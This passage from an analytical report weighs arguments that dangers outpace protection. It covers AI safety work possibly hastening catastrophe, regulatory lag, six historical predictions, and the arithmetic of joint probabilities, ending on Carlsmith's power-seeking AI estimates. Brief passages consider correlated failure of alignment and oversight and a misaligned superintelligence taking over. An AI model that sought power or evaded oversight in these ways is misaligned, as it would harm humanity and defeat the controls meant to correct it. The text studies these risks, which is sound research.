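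Thorstad's third objection, that real societies do not divide their resources in the best way, still applies to the new model. Safety from extinction is a global public good. A country that pays for it also protects countries that pay nothing, so each would rather leave the cost to the others. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so politicians who want to win the next election have little reason to spend money on them. Thorstad also notes that hardly anyone expects the environmental version of the curve to work fast enough to prevent serious damage.

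Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could overturn their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and last long enough to outweigh the benefit of getting richer. That is a fair standard, and critics who cite the public-good problem at least point to a failure that is severe and has no obvious end.

Rivalry makes this worse. In a forum discussion of the 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argues that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. In the paper's model, people become more cautious as they get richer because they have more to lose, but a government that expects a rival to take everything has the same motive for building weapons.

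### Wisdom and unity

Sagan and Ord hope for a different kind of response, in which humanity becomes wise enough to handle its power. Neither says in detail how this would happen, so Thorstad tries to fill in the details himself.

He first works out how large the change would have to be, using a risk of 20 per cent a century as an example of a pessimistic view. At that rate, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of getting through two centuries but only an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten, so it would have to become wiser quickly. That wisdom would also have to be very effective, because a long future would require a risk of perhaps 0.1 or 0.01 per cent a century, 200 to 2,000 times lower.

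Ord lists unity among the virtues humanity might acquire. If all countries acted as one, they would count the benefits of safety to everybody and not just to their own citizens. Each country's incentive to reduce existential risk would then grow in proportion to the number of people it counted. India and China each have more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so their incentive would grow less than sevenfold. Even for a country with 5 per cent, it would grow only twentyfold. Thorstad takes twentyfold as the upper limit and says this gain is substantial but far less than the pessimists need.

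Making an incentive twenty times as strong may cut risk by less than a factor of twenty. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a planner who already spends on safety and starts to value the future twenty times as much would cut the hazard rate to about an eleventh of its previous level. That would lower a risk of 20 per cent a century to roughly 2 per cent, an enormous achievement that would still leave the risk far above 0.1 per cent. The calculation supports Thorstad, but neither his estimate nor the model counts the possibility that a unified world could also end arms races.

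Greater patience might help too. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and others have tried citizens' assemblies. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could go far enough, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. He also doubts that settling other planets would end the time of perils. It would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, and a few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over the earth.

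Thorstad has shown that the case for growing wisdom is incomplete, but he hasn't shown that it is false, because several virtues together might do what none could do alone. He also deliberately leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils by helping to manage the other risks.

### Late knowledge and late law

Even a government that wants to respond may act too late. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

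The PHP developers faced a small version of this, because so much other software already depended on theirs. Nielsen makes a similar point about the suggestion that people could simply turn off a dangerous AI system. Large social media platforms would be hard to turn off even if they did more harm than good, because so many people and powerful interests depend on them.

The dilemma is a reason to expect that society's response will be late and costly, not that it will fail to respond. Nielsen says societies struggled to deal with asbestos and leaded petrol, but he thinks that for every such case there are thousands in which existing institutions largely overcame the early problems. He calls the usual approach of allowing innovation and fixing problems as they appear a "just-in-time" strategy. He expects it to work well for AI in the short term, but he worries that AI could suddenly make some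 ruinous technology easy, before any institution had time to adapt.

Lawyers call their version of this worry the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that the gap between technology and law is widening because technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are slowing down. In the US, for example, members of Congress were proposing bills against genetic discrimination by 1995, but Congress did not pass one until 2008.

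Other scholars think this picture exaggerates the lag. Lyria Bennett Moses, who also studies law and technology, argues that most new technologies need no new law, because judges can apply general rules about negligence, fraud or theft to devices nobody had imagined when the rules were made. Legislators have to act only where a technology makes an old rule unclear, ill-suited or pointless. On this view, the number of years since the last statute is very weak evidence of a lag, because an old statute may still work well.

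The critics seem right about most technology, but for existential risk the kind of general rule matters. Negligence law mostly makes people pay after they have done harm, and after an extinction no one would be left to sue. It also would not deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". A general ban is more useful because it applies before any harm is done. For example, the 1972 convention against biological weapons covers pathogens that no one had thought of when governments signed it. Anyone who claims that law is too slow should therefore check which existing rules already apply, and whether they work before the harm or only after it.

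### When safety work adds to the danger

Some critics argue that safety work on AI can make a catastrophe worse or bring it closer. This challenges the assumption made so far in this report that more protection means less risk and that the only doubt is whether it will come in time.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI SAFETY*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

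1. An AI system will certainly suffer a safety failure at some point, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful the system is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until the system is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The obvious reply is that the first step is wrong because safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas doing damage takes no precision. And even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, danger will sooner or later get ahead for a while, and a brief lapse may be enough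 for disaster.

Those are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but the argument works only if failure is practically certain. Suppose a failure now would do 1 unit of harm, and a later failure would do 10. If the safety measures only delay a failure that is bound to happen, they make the harm ten times greater, but they are worth having if they bring the chance of the system ever failing below one in ten.

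The argument also covers only the first failure. A fall ends the climb, but if an AI system killed 10,000 people, other developers could still build a stronger one. An early failure would prevent a later and worse one only if people responded by stopping or by learning how to avoid the next, so the case against safety measures depends on that response. An example from Cappelen and colleagues themselves shows the difficulty. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can protect only the village. Protecting the village makes the first attack larger, but you should obviously do it. They accept that such cases are complicated and reply that nobody can be sure a final AI catastrophe is coming whatever people do.

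A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *ai safety a climb to armageddon*, objects that the main safety measure some campaigners want is a halt to AI development, which is more like telling the climber to come down than handing her chalk. The objection seems right, and it limits the argument to measures that make AI systems safe enough for developers to keep making them more powerful.

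Nielsen gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as a real example of such a measure. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano developed it in the mid-2010s as work on alignment. It made chatbots much more polite, which helped make ChatGPT a success, and that success helped set off a very expensive race to build stronger AI.

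Nielsen thinks this will keep happening, because alignment makes AI systems better products and companies will pay for it. He calls alignment a form of safety the market supplies, but the market does not supply other kinds, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading. He argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligent AI would provide, whether or not people stay in control of it. An aligned system might refuse to help a terrorist design a virus, but someone else could use the same techniques to build one that would help. Nielsen believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

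The example shows that alignment work can speed up AI, but not by how much. Companies had strong reasons to make chatbots polite and might soon have found another way. If the method started the race a few months earlier but also greatly reduced the chance of losing control, it could easily have been worth it. Nielsen grants that alignment lowers this risk, at least in the short term, and that keeping control might well be helpful. His criticism is strongest against people who think alignment is all that safety requires.

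Another reply is that aligned AI systems could help people build defences and govern better, so protection would speed up along with the danger. Nielsen doubts that governance will keep up, but he also gives the best argument against his own view. Someone in 5000 BCE who imagined a world where each person had a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have expected widespread destruction. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen still thinks it would be foolish to assume institutions will improve fast enough this time. That is reasonable, but those institutions took thousands of years to develop, and nobody knows how much time people will have to adapt to AI or how much AI could speed up building new institutions.

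### Putting protection first

Nobody can be sure that protection will arrive in time, so the safest course is to arrange for it to come before the danger. This is the aim of differential technological development, which can work even if governments always react late.

Von Neumann doubted that anyone could "separate the lions from the lambs" among technologies, and that doubt applies here too. In a passage Clancy quotes, von Neumann cited the attempt to keep military science secret from the rest of science, which he said succeeded for perhaps five years at most.

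He was probably right about whole fields. Nobody could have had the benefits of quantum mechanics without the knowledge that helped produce nuclear weapons. But a single invention can offer protection with much less danger. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses does not teach anyone how to make one, and an air filter is no use as a weapon. Each case needs checking, though, because some technologies, such as asteroid deflection, are less purely protective than they look. Someone who wants to fund a protective technology should ask what an attacker could do with it and whether it makes the dangerous technology cheaper or more attractive.

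A separation of only a few years can also be enough. A vaccine that arrives three years before the virus protects people as well as one that arrives thirty years before. Clancy points out that if AI may soon transform the world, even the half-decade that von Neumann allowed could be very valuable.

For AI, Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds defences and better government elsewhere in society. He prefers the second kind, though he admits he does not see a complete plan. His test would steer people away from most alignment research. That seems too strict if misaligned AI is one of the main dangers, since better government outside the companies would not by itself produce a way to align a superintelligence.

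A government could also require protection to speed up whenever danger does. Gan analyses one such proposal, which would cap the monthly chance of catastrophe from each leading AI company, for example at 1 per cent. A company that reached the cap would have to slow down and move computing power from making its models more capable to making them safer. For this to work, somebody would have to measure this chance, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

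Gan's calculations also show how such a rule could fail. In the scenario from the AI Futures Project, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard rate nearly six times. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, that would take more than 17 months at Gan's assumed rate of progress. The company has at most 30 months, counting 18 for development at full speed and a year's delay before a rival might catch up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot both stay under the cap and finish in time.

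## Comparing the argument with past predictions of the same form

People have warned since at least 1798 that some danger would outrun society's ability to manage it, and the outcomes of several of these predictions are now known. A track record can show how often the warnings came true and, when they did not, which premise failed. Knowing which premise failed is probably more useful, because anyone judging a new argument can check that premise first.

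The six predictions compared here concern food, nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, antibiotics and biological disasters. Some of the dangers did not come from a technology, and most of the warnings were about disasters well short of extinction. But all six rely on the same inference, that a disaster will follow because a danger is growing faster than the means of managing it.

### Population and food

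In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the food supply in that time. Starting from a world population of one billion, he calculated that 225 years of unchecked growth would produce 512 billion people, with food for at most 10 billion. But he thought that hunger, disease and vice, or delayed marriage, would keep the population down to what the food could support.

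The two and a quarter centuries ended in 2023, when the world had about eight billion people. Under Malthus's projection, which he considered generous, food production would by then have reached ten times its 1798 level, enough to feed eight times as many people slightly better than before. Farmers did better than that, but his larger error was about population. As countries grew richer, couples chose to have fewer children even though they had plenty to eat. Premise 2 (that adequate protection will not be in place) failed, largely because the need for protection grew much more slowly than it could have.

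The biologist Paul Ehrlich revived the argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968). He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes, so he asserted premise 3 (that protection will not speed up enough) outright. Famines in that decade killed several million people, far fewer than he predicted. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the food available per person has risen from roughly 2,300 calories a day to more than 2,900. Much of the increase came from new varieties of wheat and rice. India's wheat harvest, for example, rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

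Premise 3 failed, but Ehrlich can't claim that the book caused the response. Plant breeders in Mexico had begun the work on wheat in the 1940s, and India was importing the seed before the book came out.

The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich was wrong about scarcity in general and offered to bet on it. In October 1980 the two men bet 1,000 dollars on the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, which Ehrlich's side chose (Pooley and Tupy, 2020, *Luck or insight?*). Simon would pay if the prices rose over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay if they fell. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and the inflation-adjusted price of the five metals together fell by 36 per cent.

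Simon seems to have been lucky in the dates of the bet, which people often cite as proof that technology overcomes scarcity. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) examined the prices of the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* gives the study's figure as 61.2 per cent. Yet in Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Simon wins a single long bet that starts in 1900 and ends at any point in the first 99 years. Prices can rise in most decades and still end a century lower if the occasional falls are steep enough. By 2024, however, only copper and nickel were cheaper in real terms than in 1900.

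The price of a metal also depends on much besides scarcity. Tin lost more than half its value during the bet, partly because an international scheme to prop up the price ran out of money in 1985. Simon was right that mass starvation was not coming, but the bet was poor evidence for this because it was about metal prices rather than food. Ehrlich would have been just as wrong about famine if he had won.

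### The spread of nuclear weapons

At a press conference in March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that unless the effort succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Knowledge of how to build a bomb was spreading, and diplomats had spent years in Geneva trying to contain it without reaching an agreement.

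By 1975 there were six nuclear powers, or seven counting India, which had tested a device the year before but had not built an arsenal. There are nine today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and others started weapons programs but abandoned them before building a bomb.

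Kennedy's forecast was conditional, and governments partly met the condition. They banned all but underground tests in August 1963 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. The treaty did not stop everyone, since four of today's nine nuclear powers are outside it. No one knows how many countries would have built weapons without it. Bombs are also expensive, and some countries gave up on them because an ally promised protection. Still, it seems wrong to count the forecast as a simple mistake, because Kennedy gave it as a reason for doing roughly what governments later did.

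The nuclear case is also unsettled. SIPRI counts 12,187 warheads, far below the Cold War peak, but expects the long decline to reverse in the coming years. *В SIPRI спрогнозировали рост ядерных арсеналов в мире*, a Russian news report from RBC, notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

### Counting the near misses

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several accidents came closer to causing a war than that record suggests. In November 1979, a training exercise that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live American warning system, and crews prepared to respond before officers checked the radars and found nothing. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more missiles and reported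 a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

Near misses help in estimating the risk of nuclear war because the absence of such a war is limited evidence by itself. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been under 2 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against very high rates but almost none against a rate of 1 per cent, which would still be alarming.

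Suppose there were 12 serious incidents, in line with Tegmark's count of more than a dozen. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the total risk was about 11 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was about 72 per cent. The estimate depends almost entirely on the risk per incident, which nobody can observe. A pessimist will say that the world depended on Petrov's good sense. An optimist can reply that both alarms failed to start a war because people distrust a single warning and check it, which is a safeguard rather than luck. Luck and this safeguard probably both played a part.

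Some close calls between nuclear powers result from deliberate risks rather than accidents. In May 2025, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI's yearbook as quoted in Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Better satellites would not have prevented this close call.

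### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would drift up and destroy the layer. Production was growing rapidly, and no international body had the power to limit it. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

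Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the warning and two years after the discovery of the hole. Every country has since ratified it. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole. The organization expects the ozone there to recover by about 2066.

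The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to this progress. Weather was the main reason the hole was unusually small in 2025 and the largest in a decade in 2026. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman, quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, would have been one or two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak levels.

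The treaty also has a gap for CFCs and similar substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators exempted this use because they thought that little would escape and that the use would decline. Down To Earth cites an April 2026 study which found that it instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

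Premise 3 failed more clearly here than in any of the other cases, because people responded to a specific warning with a measure designed to deal with it. The response was still slow. The treaty took 13 years, the chemicals took about 13 more to peak, and the damage will take over 60 more to heal. People could tolerate that delay because the harm was gradual and began over a nearly empty continent.

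Luck in the chemistry also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, an ozone hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anybody knew what to look for.

### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of the drug would breed resistant bacteria. Bacteria evolve resistance wherever people use antibiotics, so medicine needs a steady supply of new drugs or much more careful use of the old ones. It has had neither, and most of today's classes of antibiotic came into use before 1970.

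With antimicrobial resistance, protection did fall behind and stay behind, as the warning predicted. Researchers attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 directly to resistance (Gotkine, 2024, *In 2021, More Than 1 Million Deaths Attributed to Antimicrobial Resistance*). These people would probably have lived if their infections had responded to treatment. Resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths, including many that a working drug might not have prevented. The study behind these figures, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), forecasts 1.91 million direct deaths in 2050 and 8.22 million in which resistance is involved. Wellcome's *New forecasts reveal that 39 million deaths will be directly attributable to antimicrobial resistance* forecasts 39 million direct deaths from 2025 to 2050.

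So premises 2 and 3 have held for decades, and the result is a large and growing number of deaths but nothing like a collapse. Resistance directly caused a little under 2 per cent of all deaths worldwide in 2021. Premise 5 (that the harm will be existential in scale) failed because resistance makes separate infections harder to treat and does not kill everybody at once.

Even here, some trends have improved. Gotkine reports that the burden fell among children under five between 1990 and 2021 but rose among people over 70. AMR Insights' *Global burden of antimicrobial resistance in lower respiratory infections* (2026) reports that age-adjusted death rates linked to resistance in infections of the lungs and lower airways have declined since 1990. Vaccines and clean water prevent infections whether or not the bacteria are resistant, so a measure of protection that counts only new antibiotics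 leaves out their effect.

### The bet on a biological disaster

The past prediction closest to today's arguments is one the astronomer Martin Rees made in 2002. Hennessy, in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, quotes an early version, in which Rees bet 1,000 dollars that "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people by 2020. By bioerror Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The final version required a single event to cause a million casualties, ideally counting people who needed hospital treatment, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

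Rees made an outpacing argument. He argued that biotechnology was advancing so fast that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophe, and that governments would be no better at enforcing rules on it than they were at enforcing drug laws. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet 400 dollars against him in 2017. Pinker argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. The record also favoured Pinker, since the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and a leak from a Soviet anthrax weapons plant in 1979 killed at least 66.

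Covid-19 then passed the threshold easily. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, says that most experts favoured an animal origin when the bet fell due in January 2021. That would have made Pinker the winner, but they immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

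The better evidence did not come, so in 2022 they adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, calls the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and says that the rule supplied the fixed criterion and deadline the bet had lacked. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley expected none of the 11 to say anything, in which case Pinker would win. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that governments and scientists had still reached no consensus on the origin, and the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, still describes a laboratory leak as "plausible, though unproven".

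Under this rule, Pinker benefited if health agencies stayed silent, which they have many reasons to do. He accepts that winning would not settle the scientific question, and he told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent. Ridley, who has long argued that the leak theory deserves to be taken seriously, thinks covid is exactly what Rees predicted.

That goes too far, even if the virus did leak. Rees would deserve to win the bet, because its terms covered accidents. But Rees expected a disaster mainly because he thought the capability would spread to huge numbers of people, and this accident would have happened at a large, state-funded institute. A leak would support premise 4 (that someone or something will use the capability or set it off) by showing that professionals can set off a disaster by mistake, but it would not show that the number of people able to cause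 one had grown as fast as Rees expected. Covid, whatever its origin, was also not an existential catastrophe, and researchers had vaccines against it within a year.

### What the comparison can support

| Warning | What happened | Which premises failed or held |
|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798: population will outgrow food | Eight times as many people, with more food each | 2 failed, because the need grew more slowly than it could have |
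| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Several million died in famines | 3 failed |
| Kennedy, 1963: perhaps 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | Six or seven in 1975, nine now | 3 failed, at least so far |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974: CFCs will destroy ozone | A hole, then a treaty and slow recovery | 3 failed |
| Fleming, 1945: bacteria will become resistant | 1.14 million direct deaths in 2021 | 2 and 3 held, 5 failed |
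| Rees, 2002: a million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | Depends on the origin of covid | 4 in dispute, 5 failed |

Premise 3 failed most often, so anyone making a new outpacing argument should spend the most effort explaining why protection will not speed up this time. The cases also give some idea of how long a response takes, which is useful if the new danger comes with an estimate of how much time is left. Apart from the covid vaccines, all of these responses took at least several years from the first serious warning.

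The table has too few cases to give a reliable rate of failure, even though none of its six warnings ended in a collapse of civilisation. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for estimating a chance from a handful of cases, adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. Zero in six becomes one in eight, which is not much lower than Ord's estimate of one in six for this century. An estimate of one in a hundred would require 98 such warnings without a disaster.

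The six are not a fair sample either, because they were chosen for being famous and having good figures available. People remember failed prophecies like Ehrlich's because they make good stories, while a warning that comes true tends to become part of the history of the disaster. Some dangers never appear on such a list because nobody predicted them. A fairer test would collect every warning of this form from, say, 1970, before checking how any of them turned out.

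A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts, and then it looks like a false alarm. For ozone, this effect can be estimated. In 2009, Newman and others simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Without a calculation like this, people can claim that their warning prevented any disaster that fails to happen, and so can never be proved wrong. They can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what response would be enough and what they expect to happen without it. Kennedy said what he expected without a response but was vague about what response would be enough.

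The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasting records of experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. In 2022, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. On 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer either estimate.

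### What survivors can learn from surviving

A deeper problem with using the past to estimate the risk of extinction is that nobody could have observed the extinction of their own species. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, half of them perfectly safe and half with a 2 per cent risk of extinction each year. After a century, all 500 safe planets still have inhabitants, and so do about 66 of the dangerous ones. Historians on all 566 planets find no such extinction in their planet's past.

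People disagree about what those historians should conclude. Since 88 per cent of the surviving planets are safe, it seems reasonable for a survivor to think their own planet is probably safe. Others reply that surviving historians on a dangerous planet would find the same clean record, so they cannot use the record to tell which kind of planet they live on. The dispute may not matter much for a new technology, because even if a century of survival is good evidence about the dangers of that century, it is not evidence about a capability that did not exist then.

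The anthropic shadow also affects less of the record than people sometimes suppose. Many people would have survived a famine that killed 300 million or an attack with a virus that killed ten million, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence. It is also evidence about the risk of extinction if a technology that could kill everyone would probably cause several smaller disasters first.

### The optimist's record and the pessimist's

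This history gives a lot of support to the claim that countermeasures usually come. Optimists such as LeCun conclude that they always come, which antibiotic resistance shows is wrong. The responses came from plant breeders, diplomats, chemists and parents, most of whom had no common plan. Optimists can fairly say that a forecaster in 1968 or 1974 could not have named the measures that would work, so failing to think of one today is weak evidence that none will appear.

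Pessimists answer that all those failures allowed a second try. Harvests failed in some regions and not in others, the ozone hole appeared decades before it could have become a global disaster, and a resistant infection can kill a patient without killing everyone else. In their joint article, Rees compares the problem to finance, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. On this view, a long record of recoveries is no evidence that humanity will avoid a disaster from which it can't recover.

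Both readings fit the six cases because they concern different questions. The optimist's record is evidence that people respond once a danger has done visible but limited harm. It is little reason to expect a response before any harm occurs, although the warning about CFCs led the United States and a few other countries to ban most aerosol uses in the late 1970s, years before anyone found the ozone hole. The pessimist is right that a recoverable failure cannot show what happens after an unrecoverable one, but has not shown that the next technology's first failure will be unrecoverable. For each new technology, the two sides should argue about whether smaller disasters would come first, how many people would notice them and how long a response would take.

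Some pessimists go further and claim that past technological change itself shows existential risk to be rising. They reason that rapid progress has brought humanity to a point where it could destroy itself, so further rapid progress will increase the risk. This argument is close to circular. Michael Faraday's discoveries about electricity in the nineteenth century did no existential harm, and they count as evidence of rising risk only for someone who already believes that a later technology, such as AI, will cause a catastrophe.

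A defender can reply that existential risk always concerns the future, so the lack of past catastrophes is no objection. That is true, but the evidence then has to come from somewhere other than the list of past inventions. The period since 1945 provides some evidence that is not circular, because it does not depend on anyone's view of AI. Governments built nuclear arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours, which no earlier weapon could do, and there were documented false alarms. This supports the claim that technology can greatly enlarge the worst possible disaster. It does not establish that the next large invention will do so again, or that protection against it will come too late.

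## Deciding how much evidence to ask for

Past warnings cannot settle an argument about a technology with no track record. Anyone judging such an argument has to decide how much evidence is enough, and people often disagree about this because some are asking whether catastrophe is likely and others are asking whether to do something about it.

### Believing and acting

People ordinarily believe a claim when they think it is more likely to be true than false. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe falls far short of that, so someone who gives that estimate should say that the catastrophe will probably not happen.

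Whether 1 per cent is enough to act on depends on what the action costs and what it achieves. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a pandemic will kill 80 million people in the next ten years, and that a programme to detect new viruses early would cut this chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent. On average, the programme would save 80,000 lives. If a government will spend up to 5 million dollars to save a life, the programme is worth up to 400 billion dollars. The general rule is:

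lowest chance worth acting on = cost ÷ (deaths × share of the risk removed × value of saving a life)

| Cost of the programme | Lowest chance of the pandemic that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 1 billion dollars | 0.0025% |
| 400 billion dollars | 1% |
| 10 trillion dollars | 25% |

A government that puts the chance of the pandemic at 1 per cent should pay for the programme if it costs a billion dollars and refuse if it costs ten trillion, although its estimate is the same in both cases.

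If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, every figure in the right-hand column falls by a factor of 100, and a chance of 0.25 per cent would justify spending ten trillion dollars. This is why people who worry about extinction are willing to act on small probabilities. But the share of the risk that a measure removes is often the least certain number in the calculation. If the programme removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, each threshold would be ten times higher. An expensive measure can also cause deaths or add to some other risk, which the formula leaves out.

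A higher estimate of the risk can make action less worthwhile. *High risk, low reward* uses a model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century of human existence. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same cut is worth half a century. The cut is worth less when the risk is higher because people who survive this century will probably die out in one of the next few. This result depends on the risk staying constant, so it doesn't apply if the time of perils hypothesis is true. It also matters little to someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today.

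### Combining the premises

If five premises are each 80 per cent likely and independent of one another, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. With six such premises, it is about 26 per cent. Someone can therefore find every step of an argument convincing and still have good reason to expect the conclusion to be false.

In an outpacing argument, the premises usually do affect each other. Suppose a technology is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances quickly, each of the five premises is 95 per cent likely, and if it advances slowly, each is 65 per cent likely. Each premise is still 80 per cent likely on average, but the chance that all five are true is now about 44 per cent.

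Correlation can also lower the figure. If late protection frightens people into acting, for example, then the truth of premise 2 makes premise 3 less likely. Five premises at 80 per cent each can have any joint probability from zero, if at least one always fails, to 80 per cent, if they all stand or fall together. To allow for this, each premise needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

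chance that all are true = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

*What are the odds?* (2025) discusses this rule for the case where AI causes a catastrophe only if several layers of protection all fail, including alignment and human oversight. The formula is the same whether or not the layers depend on each other, but dependence can change the numbers that go into it. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50 per cent chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail 25 per cent of the time. But if people use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, a failure of alignment could cause oversight to fail too. If oversight fails in 90 per cent of the cases where alignment has failed, both fail 45 per cent of the time.

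Multiplying the probabilities of the premises also gives the chance of catastrophe by only one route. If a second, independent route has a 10 per cent chance, the total chance of catastrophe in the first example rises from 33 per cent to just under 40.

People may also not know what probability to give each premise. Suppose that for each of the five, the right figure is equally likely to be 60 or 100 per cent. The average result is still 33 per cent, but half the time the right answer is at least 36 per cent, and the other half it is 22 per cent or less. Finding out which case is the real one then becomes valuable. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues on similar grounds that researchers should pay less attention to broad questions such as when people will create advanced AI. Bates thinks the best early sign of how dangerous AI is will be whether alignment turns out to be easy, and that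 researchers have neglected this question.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
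| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
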